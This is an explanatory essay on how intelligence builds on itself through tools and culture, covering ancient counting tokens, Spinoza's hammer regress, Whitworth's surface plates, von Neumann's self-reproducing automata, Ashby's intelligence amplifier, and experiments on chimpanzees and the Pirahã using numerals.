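# How intelligence builds on itself through tools and culture

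## What it means to use intelligence to gain more intelligence

People use their intelligence to invent notations, tools and methods that add to it. With that added ability, they can solve problems that were out of reach before, including some about making better tools. This process is commonly called bootstrapping. Most of the evidence for it comes from human culture, where it has run for many thousands of years, but engineers have also tried to bring it about on purpose, first with computers and more recently with artificial intelligence.

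### From tallies to computers

Much of the early history of counting survives in clay and bone. A herder who cuts one notch in a bone for each sheep can check in the evening whether any have strayed, even if he has no word for how many he owns. In *Before Numerals*, the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat traces the counting devices of the ancient Middle East from bone tallies through clay tokens to numerical signs on tablets, and finds that they represented quantity more and more abstractly.

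The tokens appeared about 7500 BC, along with farming. Each kind of goods had its own shape. An ovoid stood for a jar of oil and a cylinder for an animal, so recording three jars took three ovoids. Schmandt-Besserat's *Tokens and Writing* (2013) explains that an official could budget the grain for a festival by moving tokens about in rows and columns, without handling the goods themselves. But the number of shapes grew from about 12 at the start to some 350 by 3500 BC. Around 3300 BC accountants began to seal the tokens for an unpaid debt inside hollow clay balls, first pressing each token into the wet surface to leave a mark showing what was inside. People could read the marks, so they didn't really need the tokens, and within a century solid tablets bearing only the marks had replaced the balls.

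By about 3100 BC, scribes had separated numbers from the things they counted. A tablet from Godin Tepe in Iran records 33 jars of oil with three round marks worth ten each, three wedges worth one each, and a sign for "jar of oil". Seven signs replaced 33 tokens and, on Schmandt-Besserat's account, scribes could now use the same numerals to count anything else. She takes this as the beginning of abstract number. But the tablets are weaker evidence of what scribes could think than of what they could record. Someone who used different counters for oil and sheep may still have known that three jars and three sheep were the same number of things.

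Later mathematicians built on numerals. In a place-value notation, such as the ten digits that Indian mathematicians developed, every column follows the same rules, so a clerk can add numbers of any size by repeating the same short routine. In algebra, mathematicians then replaced numerals with letters. The French mathematician François Viète began using letters for known quantities as well as unknown ones in 1591, which allowed a single formula to give the solution to a whole family of problems.

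The British psychologist Richard Gregory (2001), in *Hands-on Science*, called this side of mathematics "handle-turning" because an algorithm is essentially a mechanical process. Inventors built machines to carry out such processes. In the 1640s Blaise Pascal made an adding machine that carried digits automatically: when a wheel passed nine, it pushed the next wheel forward by one. In the 1820s Charles Babbage designed a more ambitious machine that used the differences between numbers. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 differ by 3, 5, 7, 9, and those differences always grow by 2, so a machine can keep producing squares using only addition. With more layers of differences, the same method works for any polynomial, a formula built from whole-number powers. Just over a century later, Claude Shannon showed that electrical switches could carry out George Boole's algebra of true and false. Digital computers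 are based on that result, and engineers now design new chips with programs that run on older ones.

The steps in this chain did not have to happen in this order. By about 80 BC, according to Gregory's dating, Greek craftsmen had built a geared device that tracked the cycles of the sun and moon, and they did it without Viète's notation. But an accountant with a bag of tokens could not have gone straight to designing Babbage's engine, however hard they tried, because the design starts from a theorem that the accountant had no way to write down.

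### Ability with a resource and without it

Everything in that chain is a resource, meaning anything a thinker makes or adopts that helps it solve problems. Resources include physical tools, notations, methods, programs, institutions and single words. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Language, embodiment, and the cognitive niche*, gives the example of the word "ninety-eight". Hardly anyone can picture 98 things as distinct from 97, but anyone who has learned the word knows it names an exact quantity between 97 and 99.

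Assisted ability is what a thinker can do with a resource, and unaided ability is what the thinker can still do without it. In *Person-plus*, the psychologist David Perkins (1993) makes the same distinction between the "person-plus" and the "person-solo", using the example of a student of medieval history with a well-kept notebook. Perkins would credit the student and the notebook together, whereas most theories of learning credit the student only with what is in the head. He argues that what matters is how readily the student can get at the knowledge, whether it is in the head or in the notebook. He concedes that a notebook and a good memory are not exactly interchangeable.

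When we call someone "unaided", we always need to say which aids are missing, because nobody has met an adult who has none. Gregory remarked in The Psychologist that people are "hopeless at mathematics without written symbols", but a person without pencil and paper still has number words and the multiplication table, which earlier people made.

Dennett (1992), in *Verbal Language as a Communicative System*, defines intelligence as the capacity to extract information from the world and put it to good use. This section uses a little more measurable definition, which is success over a range of problems. Intelligence in this sense is a disposition, so a mathematician keeps it while asleep, because what counts is what she would get right if she tried. The range matters as much as the success. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, the case for ranking people far above other primates rests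 on the variety of problems they can solve, from arithmetic to politics. If two thinkers can each solve problems that the other can't, there is no plain answer to which has more intelligence. A thinker has clearly gained intelligence when they can still solve all the old problems and some new ones too.

### Three claims that people run together

Suppose an astronomer in 1620 buys a table of logarithms, the first of which John Napier published in 1614. The table turns multiplication into addition. To multiply two numbers, the astronomer looks up their logarithms, adds them, and finds the number whose logarithm is the sum. Saying that the table makes the astronomer more intelligent could mean any of three things.

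Gaining intelligence could mean that he does more with the table open in front of him, which he plainly does. Calculations that took days now take hours, and he attempts some he would have given up on without it.

Saying that a tool has made someone more intelligent could mean that the person can do more without it, which is a separate claim and may be false. *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes changes in performance that occur only during interaction with a tool from changes that are more general and last longer. Perkins's example of a student's history notebook shows how both can come from one resource. The notebook holds facts the student has forgotten, and organising it has also helped the student remember some of the history better. The cognitive scientist Robert Goldstone, in *Building Inner Tools*, gives another example of lasting change: small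 regions of the brain that specialise in recognising written words. Writing is less than about six thousand years old, too recent for those regions to have evolved for reading, so training must adapt older tissue to the task. Goldstone calls such changes tools too, though they are inside the head.

Using intelligence to gain more intelligence could also mean that an astronomer who uses logarithms, or someone like him, becomes better at making the next tool. Nobody could have designed the slide rule, for example, before logarithms existed. Within about a decade of Napier's tables, the English mathematician William Oughtred made one by placing two logarithmic scales side by side, so that a user could add lengths by sliding one scale along the other.

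Using intelligence to gain more intelligence is cumulative only if the gains include getting better at making tools. If a community's tools help only with daily work, its members may keep inventing at their old pace for centuries, but they will only make tools that the founders could have made. Once those run out, invention stops. If the tools also help in making tools, the community can make things that the founders could not. Making a tool is itself a problem, so we should ask of any resource whether it helps solve that problem.

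The gain in intelligence may depend on having the tool at hand, as when Babbage needed algebra on paper in front of him, or it may stay with the person, as when an engineer internalises a method and carries it to the next design. In a 1993 chapter, reprinted in part in New Learning Online's *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, Gavriel Salomon suggested that person and tool might both grow, so that they are more intelligent together each time they rejoin. He had no measurements to support this.

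This is also why a faster hammer does not count. A roofer who drives nails twice as fast finishes the same roofs sooner and faces the same problems on the next one. The hammer would count if it helped him solve something, say by letting him build and break ten trial joints in the time he used to need for one. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes the computing pioneer's ideas, makes a similar distinction. A team that improves cattle ranching is not bootstrapping, but a team that improves collaboration tools may be, if it uses them in its own work. The boundary is blurred in practice, since better ranching feeds more people who have time to think, and the clay tokens themselves came in with farming. But a food surplus changes how much thinking gets done without necessarily changing which problems any of the thinkers can solve.

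### Stored answers and fresh work

In *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, Gregory (1997) describes an old puzzle. Knowledgeable people seem especially intelligent, yet the more a person knows, the less intelligence they need to solve a given problem. Gregory's answer is that "intelligence" has two senses. Kinetic intelligence is actively working out a problem, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Potential intelligence is a stock of available answers, as in "military intelligence". He named them by rough analogy with energy in use and stored energy in physics.

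A multiplication table is potential intelligence. Someone once worked out that seven eights are 56, and a child who looks it up need not do so again. The child still needs some kinetic intelligence to see that the problem calls for multiplication. Gregory adds that kinetic intelligence is also needed to build the store of answers in the first place, by discovery and testing. The work saved by using stored answers can then go into adding new ones. He also saw that the analogy with energy is imperfect, because a raised weight can fall only once, while many children can use the same table without using it up. He makes an exception for secret knowledge. Because most answers can be reused in this way, gains in intelligence can more easily build on each other.

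In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the idea to physical tools, using Gregory's example of a pair of scissors. Scissors are a product of intelligence and also a source of it, since whoever receives them can make a clean cut without working out how two blades and a pivot should meet. Dennett therefore calls tool use a "two-way sign of intelligence", because it takes some intelligence to recognise and maintain a tool, and the tool gives its user more intelligence the better it is designed.

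Dennett placed these tool users in a larger scheme, which he had set out in *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994). Evolution fixes the behaviour of the simplest creatures. "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try actions and repeat those that work, provided they survive the attempt. "Popperian" creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test an action against an inner model of the world. "Gregorian" creatures add tools that others have designed to that model, especially words. People with these tools start from other people's results, and Dennett notes that almost anyone today can easily understand ideas that were unthinkable to the geniuses of two generations ago.

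Dennett cites the view of anthropologists that tool use arrived together with a major increase in intelligence, but the increase could have caused the tool use rather than resulted from it. His chimpanzee example is better evidence that tools confer intelligence. Some wild groups fish for termites with sticks, while others never do, even though termites are nearby. The groups belong to one species, so a difference in brains is unlikely to explain this, and those that use sticks solve a feeding problem that the others do not. The gain is small and limited to a very narrow range of problems, as it is with scissors. Words and numerals are stronger cases because they help with so many different problems, including what to make next.

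### The parts of the process

For intelligence to build on itself, several things have to go right, and each can fail separately. The process must first get started, which raises a regress that Spinoza discussed in the seventeenth century: forging a hammer seems to require a hammer. Then the resource has to help its user, which doesn't happen automatically. Perkins reports studies in which students used word processors mainly to fix spelling and small points of style, and hardly ever to reorganise a text. Experienced writers did reorganise, as they had already been doing more painfully by hand. The potential intelligence was available to both groups, but only the experienced writers had the skill to use it.

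Next, people have to use the gain to make better resources, which was the centre of Engelbart's plan. They also have to preserve what they have gained, because it can be lost when its inventors die.

Keeping gains in intelligence depends on social learning, which is learning from what others do or have made. A young chimpanzee learns socially when it takes up termite fishing after watching its mother. An apprentice working alone also learns socially by taking apart a lock that someone else made.

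A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that stops it from turning back. Researchers on culture use the word for transmission faithful enough to preserve an improvement until somebody adds the next one. Improvements can still be lost. For example, no gearing as complex as the Greek calendar device's survives from the thousand years after it.

When the ratchet holds, the result is cumulative cultural evolution, in which socially learned skills and artefacts improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone. Accounting, for example, took many generations to develop, with more than four thousand years between the first tokens and the tablet recording 33 jars of oil. Going beyond what one individual could invent is a demanding standard, though, and researchers need models and experiments to tell whether a given tradition meets it.

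Finally, the gains from using intelligence this way can run into limits. Some part of the work may not speed up, or the remaining problems may be harder than the ones already solved. The token system had begun to run into such limits by 3500 BC. Every further kind of goods needed another shape, and the newer tokens, shaped like miniature garments, vessels and tools, took much more skill to model than plain cones and spheres, probably enough to need specialists. Numerals, rather than more tokens, solved these problems by changing how the system worked, but there is no guarantee that every limit has such a solution.

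## How the first tool can be made without earlier tools

If people make better tools with the tools they already have, it is hard to see how anyone made the first one. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza posed this puzzle about hammers and answered it briefly. Engineers and mathematicians have since worked out cases that show in more detail how a crude starting point can lead to something better.

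### The hammer that needs a hammer

Spinoza, in *On the Improvement of the Understanding*, was looking for the best method of finding truth. English readers also know the work as the *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*. Spinoza left it unfinished, and it appeared in 1677, after his death. A sceptic could object that he would need a second method to find the best one, a third to find the second, and so on, so that nobody could ever know anything. Spinoza replied that the same reasoning would prove that nobody can work iron:

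1. To work iron, a smith needs a hammer.
2. A hammer exists only if somebody has made it.
3. To make a hammer, a smith needs another hammer and other tools.
4. So before every hammer there must have been another one, without end.
5. Nobody can have worked through an endless series of hammers, so nobody can work iron.

Smiths do work iron, so at least one of the steps must be wrong. Spinoza rejects the third step, which assumes that a tool can only be made with tools as good as itself. In his account, people began with "the instruments supplied by nature", presumably hands, stones and sticks. With these they did very easy work, slowly and badly. The things they made let them do harder work with less labour and better results, and eventually they built complicated machines.

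Some useful tools must come ready-made, because otherwise making even the crudest hammer would require already having one. A tool must also be able to make something better than itself, because otherwise people who started with stones would never have had anything better. Nobody made a river cobble, for example, but a smith can use one to beat hot iron into a better hammer.

Spinoza then applies the reply to the mind. He says the intellect uses its "native strength" to make its own instruments. These give it strength for further work, which produces new instruments, and so on until it reaches "the summit of wisdom". A child learning arithmetic does something similar. She can count on her fingers to find that three fours make twelve, and once she has memorised enough such results, she can multiply numbers she would never have the patience to count.

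This answers the regress, because the sceptic claims that starting is impossible, and one possible way of starting refutes that. But "native strength" only names the starting ability without explaining it. Spinoza defines it in a note as strength that external causes have not given us, and leaves the rest for a later work. A biologist would now look for its origin in human evolution. The argument also doesn't show that anyone will reach the summit. If each new tool brings half as much improvement as the one before, the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and people could improve forever without their total gain reaching 2.

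### Descartes's blacksmith

René Descartes had made almost the same comparison a few decades earlier, in his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*. He probably wrote the *Rules* in the 1620s and never finished them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method*. Brissey (2014), in *Rule VIII of Descartes' Regulae ad directionem ingenii*, quotes the passage in full. Descartes imagines a man who wants to be a blacksmith but has no tools. The man uses a hard stone or a rough lump of iron as an anvil and a rock as a hammer, and makes a pair of tongs out of wood. He then makes hammers, an anvil and tongs for himself before he forges swords or helmets for other people.

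Descartes thought philosophers should work in the same order. They start with only some rough precepts, which seem to be innate, and should use these to find whatever else is most essential for investigating truth before they try to settle disputes or solve mathematical problems.

Spinoza's version does not include this advice about when to make tools. Following it takes time that a smith could spend making swords to sell. If good tongs take him ten days to make and save him one day on each sword, they save him time overall only from the eleventh sword onwards. A smith who expects to make only three swords is better off with wooden tongs.

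Scholars disagree about what the smith's crude first tools stand for. Daniel Garber and John Schuster think they stand for the rules of method Descartes had already laid down, which would mean he had come to treat those rules as provisional. Brissey thinks Descartes never doubted his basic procedure of reducing a hard question to simple, self-evident ones and then reasoning back up from them. On this reading, the smith already has the skill, and only the objects he works with are provisional.

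The disagreement matters for bootstrapping in general. If Garber and Schuster are right about the comparison, thinkers can use their first methods to find better ones and then drop the first ones altogether, whereas if Brissey is right, one core ability stays the same while everything around it improves. Human history contains some of both, as when accountants replaced clay tokens with numerals but still relied on the same eyesight to read them.

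It is unclear whether Spinoza took the comparison from Descartes. A post on the blog My Spinoza Research Diary, *The tool analogy in Spinoza's 'On the Improvement of the Understanding'* (2018), reports the philosopher Daniel Whistler's suggestion that Spinoza was arguing against Descartes, or against someone like him who wanted a complete method before starting to philosophise. After comparing the two passages, the blogger suspected that Spinoza was agreeing with Descartes. The passages closely resemble each other, but the *Rules* did not appear in print during Spinoza's lifetime, so he would have had to see a manuscript or hear about the passage from someone else.

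### The true idea that the mind starts with

In Spinoza's account of the mind, a "true idea" plays the role of the river cobble, and he simply states that we have one. He first distinguishes an idea from its object. The idea of a circle, unlike the circle itself, has no centre or circumference. But the idea is also real, so we can think about it too. Someone who knows Peter can reflect on that knowledge, and then knows that they know him.

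Spinoza points out that we can know Peter without first knowing that we know him, but we must know him before we can know that we do. He defines method as this kind of reflection on what we know, or "the idea of an idea". The first knowledge therefore comes before any method, and the regress of methods stops there. The mind learns to tell its true idea from fictions and doubtful ideas and uses it as a standard, and every further idea it gains becomes another instrument.

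One of Spinoza's examples shows how people could make a first tool without earlier ones, although he uses it to make a different point. Suppose we want a number that is to 3 as 4 is to 2. Most people can see that it is 6 without using a rule. They may then notice that multiplying 4 by 3 and dividing by 2 also gives 6, and try the same rule where the answer is less obvious. For a number that is to 23 as 51 is to 17, the rule gives 69. Spinoza considered such a rule very uncertain if it rested only on a few easy cases, and he contrasted it with Euclid's proof. Still, people could see the answer to the easy case before they had the rule, and could use that answer to test it.

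Spinoza himself raises an obvious objection. We need some reason to believe that the idea we start from is true. If the reason is a proof, that proof needs another proof to support it, and the regress returns. He answers that truth makes itself manifest, and that anyone who happened to reason in the right order from a true idea would never have doubted it. He adds that "by valid reasoning I have established valid reasoning". This would be circular as an argument against someone who doubts reasoning, because it relies on what they doubt. Spinoza doesn't seem to mind. He thinks that anyone who still doubts is either arguing in bad faith or suffering from "complete mental blindness".

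The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Epistemology and Philosophy of Mind* (2022) traces part of this confidence to Spinoza's metaphysics. He held that the most basic case of thinking is God's, which is never mistaken, and that human minds are parts of God's intellect. De Bruyn (2014), in *Spinoza's Concept of Emending the Intellect*, likewise argues that the project has to start from true ideas of God's essence. But such ideas are a much more demanding starting point than the mental equivalent of a rough stone, and a sceptic who doubts ordinary reasoning is unlikely to accept that we have them.

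The comparison with hammers is weakest at this point. A smith can find out whether a stone makes a good hammer by hitting the iron with it, but an idea can seem self-evident and still be false. Spinoza wanted knowledge that could not possibly be wrong, and people don't need that certainty to make better tools. They need abilities that work often enough and some way of catching their mistakes. Machinists have found a way to catch mistakes without comparing their work with something more accurate.

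### Flat surfaces from rough ones

A surface plate is a slab of metal with a very flat face, which machinists use to check whether other things are flat. The easiest way to make one is to compare it with a plate that is already flat, so making the first flat plate is the same problem as making the first hammer. Machinists solve it by making three plates at once. The technique is named after the English engineer Joseph Whitworth, who presented his surface plates to the British Association in Glasgow in 1840. According to the website CircuitousRoot, which reprints an account of the talk, he showed that the finished plates would float on each other almost without friction.

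Chest of Books' *Generating Surface Plates* describes the steps. The worker smears plate A with a thin mixture of red lead and oil and rubs it against plate B. The colour comes off on B where the plates touch, so the worker scrapes a little metal from both at those places. After many rounds, the plates touch over their whole surfaces, but they may still not be flat, because a bulging plate fits perfectly into a hollow one.

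The third plate settles the matter. Take one point on the surface, and let *a* be the height of plate A there, above or below a perfect plane. Let *b* and *c* be the heights of the other two plates at the same point. When two plates fit, every rise in one meets an equal dip in the other, so A and B fit when *a* = −*b*. If all three pairs fit, then:

*a* = −*b*, *b* = −*c*, *a* = −*c*

The first two equations give *a* = *c*. Putting that into the third gives *a* = −*a*, so *a* is zero, and *b* and *c* are zero too. Suppose A bulges by a tenth of a millimetre in the middle. B can fit it only with a hollow of the same depth, and C can fit B only with a bulge like A's. When the worker puts A and C together, the two bulges meet, and the colour shows where to scrape. Bharat Skills, an Indian government training programme, teaches apprentices that all three plates mate only when all three are flat.

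This short proof leaves out that the worker has to turn one plate over to put two plates face to face, which swaps its left and right sides. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* shows the result with three sheets of paper, each marked "high" at two opposite corners and "low" at the other two, like a slightly twisted tray. When one sheet is folded over onto another, every high corner lands on a low one. Three plates with the same twist can therefore pass every test without being flat. To reveal the twist, the worker repeats the comparisons with one plate of each pair turned by 90 degrees, so that high corners meet high corners.

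The worker starts with a scraper, some red lead and three plates, none of them flat, and finishes with plates flatter than anything else in the workshop. They do this by comparing the plates' errors with each other, and by knowing the geometry that makes three plates enough when two are not. The method can't remove errors too small for the red lead to show. It also depends on flat surfaces being the only ones that fit together in every pairing and at every angle. Comparison alone couldn't produce a metre rod, because three rods can match exactly in length without any of them being a metre long. Once one flat plate exists, machinists can use it to check any number of others directly, which makes the next one much less work.

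### How complicated a maker has to be

The worker who scrapes the plates is much more complicated than the plates. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann discussed whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself, or more so. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered self-copying trivial, since crystals copy themselves without growing more complex. He wanted to know how complex something has to be before its descendants can become more complex still. *From Idea to Reality* explains that he also hoped for automata, or self-operating machines, that could solve real scientific and engineering problems.

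Von Neumann saw good reasons both for and against the idea that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. In general, a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it and instructions for building it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations they have become more complicated.

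To resolve this, he described an automaton with three working parts. A constructor can build any machine from a coded description of it, a copier duplicates descriptions, and a controller runs the other two. The controller has the copier make two copies of a description. The constructor uses up one copy building the machine, and the controller attaches the other to the result. If the description is of the constructor, copier and controller themselves, the automaton produces a complete second automaton with its own description attached.

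The constructor only has to follow plans, which are supplied separately, so it does not need a built-in plan of everything it will ever make. This removes the reason for thinking that each generation must be simpler than the last. Von Neumann then added a fourth part to the description. This part could be any machine, and the automaton now builds it along with the copy of itself. If a random change alters the description of the fourth part, the offspring has a different fourth part and passes it on. Some of these changes could be improvements. A change to one of the other three parts usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

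A machine has to be fairly complicated before it can follow any plan it receives. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain threshold of complication can make only simpler automata, while those above it can make others that are equally or more complicated. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, assuming simple parts of a dozen or two kinds, but admitted that he had no good estimate and no exact definition of complication. The later paper *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* defines complication by a "generation rank" and proves that in most cases the rank falls from parent to descendant. Only entities whose rank reaches a certain threshold can avoid this decline.

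If a similar threshold applies to thinkers, Spinoza's reply needs the extra condition that whoever uses the first tools, however crude, must already be capable enough to make something better. Such a threshold is only a speculative explanation for why chimpanzees that fish for termites with sticks have not gone on to make much more advanced tools. Unlike animals, von Neumann's automata have unlimited energy and ready-made parts, and nobody has measured an animal's mind in units that would allow the comparison. Von Neumann also did not explain how the first automaton above the threshold could arise.

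### Getting more out than the designer put in

The random changes in von Neumann's scheme are useful only if something picks out the good ones. The British psychiatrist Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, argued that intelligence consists mainly of this selection. In his view, new ideas are easy to produce. A child who doodles long enough will eventually write down a correct equation, along with many false ones. After learning some mathematics, the child stops writing the false ones and so becomes "not more but less productive". Ashby therefore proposed that people could build a machine more intelligent than themselves by connecting a source of random possibilities to a device that selects the right answer.

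Ashby expected critics to say that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select, and so can do no more than the designer. He compared them to medieval engineers, who could have argued that no machine driven by a man could do more work than the man put into it. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace keeps a whole factory running. This doesn't break the law of conservation of energy, because the burning coal supplies most of the energy and the stoker only moves the coal to where it can burn.

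Ashby thought selection could also work in two stages, and he measured it in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A man who needs a plumber knows of two, Brown and Green, and makes a one-bit selection by choosing Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of about 15.6 bits, since 2 to the power of 15.6 is roughly 50,000. The man's one-bit decision has brought about a much larger selection. The secretary succeeds only because somebody else compiled the directory, so the extra selection has to come from somewhere, but it doesn't have to come from the man who wanted the plumber.

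Ashby had also built a machine, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It consisted of four connected boxes, each with a needle, and a bystander could set the connections at random. If the needles did not settle in the middle, the machine changed its own settings until they did, trying combinations from a stock of about 300,000 that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He had built in the test for success but had not worked out which combinations would pass it.

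A smith is often in the same position. He may not know how to design the best possible hammer, but he can tell which of two hammers breaks less often and keep that one. To improve tools this way, makers only need to recognise a better tool when they have one. If they can't, trying more variations won't help.

Even with a reliable test, a search may take far too long. Ashby gives the example of a problem with 1,000 components, each of which could take any of 100 values. There are 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations, more than any machine could ever try. But if each component can be tested separately, the search needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby believed that many real problems can be split up this way, at least partly, though he conceded that nobody had properly studied how many.

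Earlier discoveries shorten the search too. A searcher who knows about similar problems can avoid places where a solution is unlikely, and can test possibilities on a good model faster than in the real world. Ashby's example is the discovery of Neptune. The astronomers Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams tried to explain why Uranus was straying from its expected path. They searched for the unknown planet with pencil and paper, using inherited mathematics, and located it within a few months. Ashby reckoned that a search by telescope alone might have taken a lifetime.

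## How a tool makes a thinker more capable, and what remains without it

Le Verrier and Adams could search for Neptune by calculation because earlier mathematicians had developed the methods. Most resources similarly let people do more than they could alone. But we can't tell from how much more they can do how the resource helps, or whether any of the benefit lasts once it is gone. Psychologists have studied both questions by giving people or chimpanzees a resource and then taking it away.

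### Keeping information outside the head

*Word, Niche and Super-Niche* (Clark, 2005) describes how expert bartenders keep track of several orders on a busy night. Different drinks go in differently shaped glasses, so they set out the right glass for each order, in sequence, and can then see what comes next instead of having to remember it. The psychologist King Beach, whose study Clark draws on, found that experienced bartenders made many more mistakes when all the glasses were identical. They had become better at using glasses to keep track of orders, but not necessarily at remembering orders without them.

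Chimpanzees can do something like this too. *Counting in Chimpanzees* (Boysen, 1993) describes a two-year project at Ohio State University that taught numerals to three young chimpanzees, including Sheba. The animals began by putting one biscuit in each of six compartments of a tray. Then they matched one, two or three gumdrops to cards bearing the same number of markers, and the researchers replaced the cards with numerals one at a time. When the researchers introduced the numeral 4, without using a marker card first, Sheba started touching, tapping and moving the items before she chose a numeral, as small children do when they learn to count.

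Moving a counted sweet to one side records that it has been counted. In three months of video, the number of times Sheba, a chimpanzee, touched the items correlated at 0.77 with the number of items and at 0.63 with the numeral she picked, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is consistent with her keeping track, but it doesn't prove that touching made her more accurate, since a bigger pile has more items to touch anyway.

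Number words hold more abstract information. Clark adopts an account by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, in which exact arithmetic draws on three abilities. Two are biological. People can tell one, two and three things apart at a glance, and they can estimate larger amounts well enough to distinguish 8 dots from 16, but not amounts much closer together. Neither ability is enough to think of exactly 98. That requires the third ability, using number words, which people have to learn.

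Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues (1999) tested the account in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* with people who spoke both Russian and English. The participants learned a set of sums in one language and were later tested in both. Some problems asked for the exact answer, and others only for the closer of two rough answers. Switching to the untrained language slowed people's exact answers but did not affect their estimates. In brain scans, exact sums activated speech-related areas of the left frontal lobe, while estimates activated areas in both parietal lobes that process visual and spatial information.

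But someone who memorises sums in Russian may only have memorised Russian phrases, and might still be able to think of an exact number without words. A better test is to study people who have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues worked with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has none. They put down a row of spools of thread and asked people to lay out the same number of balloons. With the spools in view, the Pirahã were almost always right, even with ten. They made more mistakes when the researchers hid the spools first or dropped them into a can one by one.

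So the Pirahã understood what it means for two sets to match exactly, but they lacked a good way to remember an exact quantity, which an English speaker does by remembering a word like "seven". Helping people remember quantities is a more modest role for number words than creating the idea of exact quantity, but arithmetic would hardly be possible without it.

### Swapping a hard problem for an easier one

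A chimpanzee shown a cup can pick out another cup. It has much more trouble seeing that a pair of identical cups is like a pair of identical shoes. The pairs share only the relation of sameness, so the animal has to compare relations instead of objects. Before 1997, researchers had found this ability only in chimpanzees that had learned an artificial language.

Thompson, Oden and Boysen (*Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, 1997) tested three chimpanzees that had no language training but had worked with numerals and other tokens. The researchers rewarded them whether or not they chose correctly, so the test could not teach them the answer. All three matched relations to relations without being shown how, and did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee with years of language training.

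Clark reports the researchers' explanation that a token turns a problem about relations into a problem about objects. A chimpanzee that has learned to associate a yellow triangle with any pair of identical things and a red circle with any pair of different things recalls the triangle when it sees two cups, and again when it sees two shoes. It then only has to notice that one triangle is like the other, which is as easy as matching cups. This works even when no token is present.

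However, nobody has observed a chimpanzee recalling a triangle. The chimpanzees had also had many other kinds of training, and with only three animals it is hard to tell which part mattered. Nor do tokens seem to be strictly necessary. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* describes an experiment in which Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson, who had also led the chimpanzee study, set 29 baboons a similar task on touch screens. Six of the baboons learned it without language, though it took them thousands of trials. If Clark is right about the triangles, the tokens made it quicker to learn something that a few primates can learn without them. Flemming and Kennedy (2011), in *Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) relational matching*, are more cautious still, pointing out that individual chimpanzees differ so much that these studies provide little evidence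 about the species.

### Sheba and the sweets

Boysen's group discovered another benefit of symbols while trying to study deception. In *Responses to Quantity*, Boysen and Berntson (1995) let a chimpanzee point to one of two dishes of sweets. The dish it pointed to went to a second chimpanzee, and the first chimpanzee got the other dish. It should have pointed to the smaller amount, but it chose the larger one on nearly every trial. Increasing the difference from one sweet against two to one against six did not help. The researchers then swapped the animals' roles. The second chimpanzee had spent 24 sessions receiving the sweets that the first one pointed to, but it did no better.

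In *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996) extended the test to five chimpanzees, with no second animal present, to find out whether rivalry was the problem. A later review from the laboratory, *Primate Numerical Competence*, reports that over 20 sessions of 16 trials each, the five animals picked the smaller amount only 26 to 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

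The researchers then replaced the sweets with numerals. From the first trial, the chimpanzees pointed to the smaller numeral and collected the larger reward. They had known what the numerals meant for years and had apparently learned the rule too, but they couldn't follow it while looking at two piles of food. When the researchers brought back the sweets, the chimpanzees' choices fell below chance again.

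Greed doesn't fully explain why the chimpanzees reached for the larger pile. When Boysen's group used piles of gravel instead but still rewarded the chimpanzees with sweets, the chimpanzees as a group did not do significantly better. They seem drawn to a large pile of anything. Clark suggests that numerals help because they are visually simple and don't look like more or less of anything, so the animal can attend to them instead and choose by what it knows.

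Clark says the numerals were on covers over the treats, but in the experiments they replaced the treats. This matters because hiding the food might have been enough to improve the choices. Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006), in *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, tested 18 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans, and found that they chose better when coloured lids covered the food. But the apes had first learned which colour went with which amount, so the lids were symbols too.

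Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999), in *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, separated the two explanations better by pairing one numeral with one dish of sweets. The chimpanzees chose well above chance on these mixed pairs, about as well as with two numerals. The food was in plain sight, and an animal that just reached for it would have been right only when the food was the smaller amount. Having to read even one numeral seems to change how a chimpanzee judges quantity.

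In the study by Vlamings and colleagues, a few individuals of each species learned to point to the smaller amount without the help of numerals. Uher and Call retested apes that had solved the task 6 to 19 months earlier and found that they could still do it, even with pairs of amounts they had never seen. So some apes can learn the restraint that Sheba showed only with numerals, although most don't.

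People may depend on words in a similar way without noticing. Clark describes experiments by Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson (1999) in which somebody hides an object in a corner of a room, spins the searcher round and lets them look for it. The shape of the room narrows the search to two corners, and the colour of one wall identifies the right one. Small children notice both clues but use only the shape. They start combining them around the time they can say things like "to the right of the long green wall".

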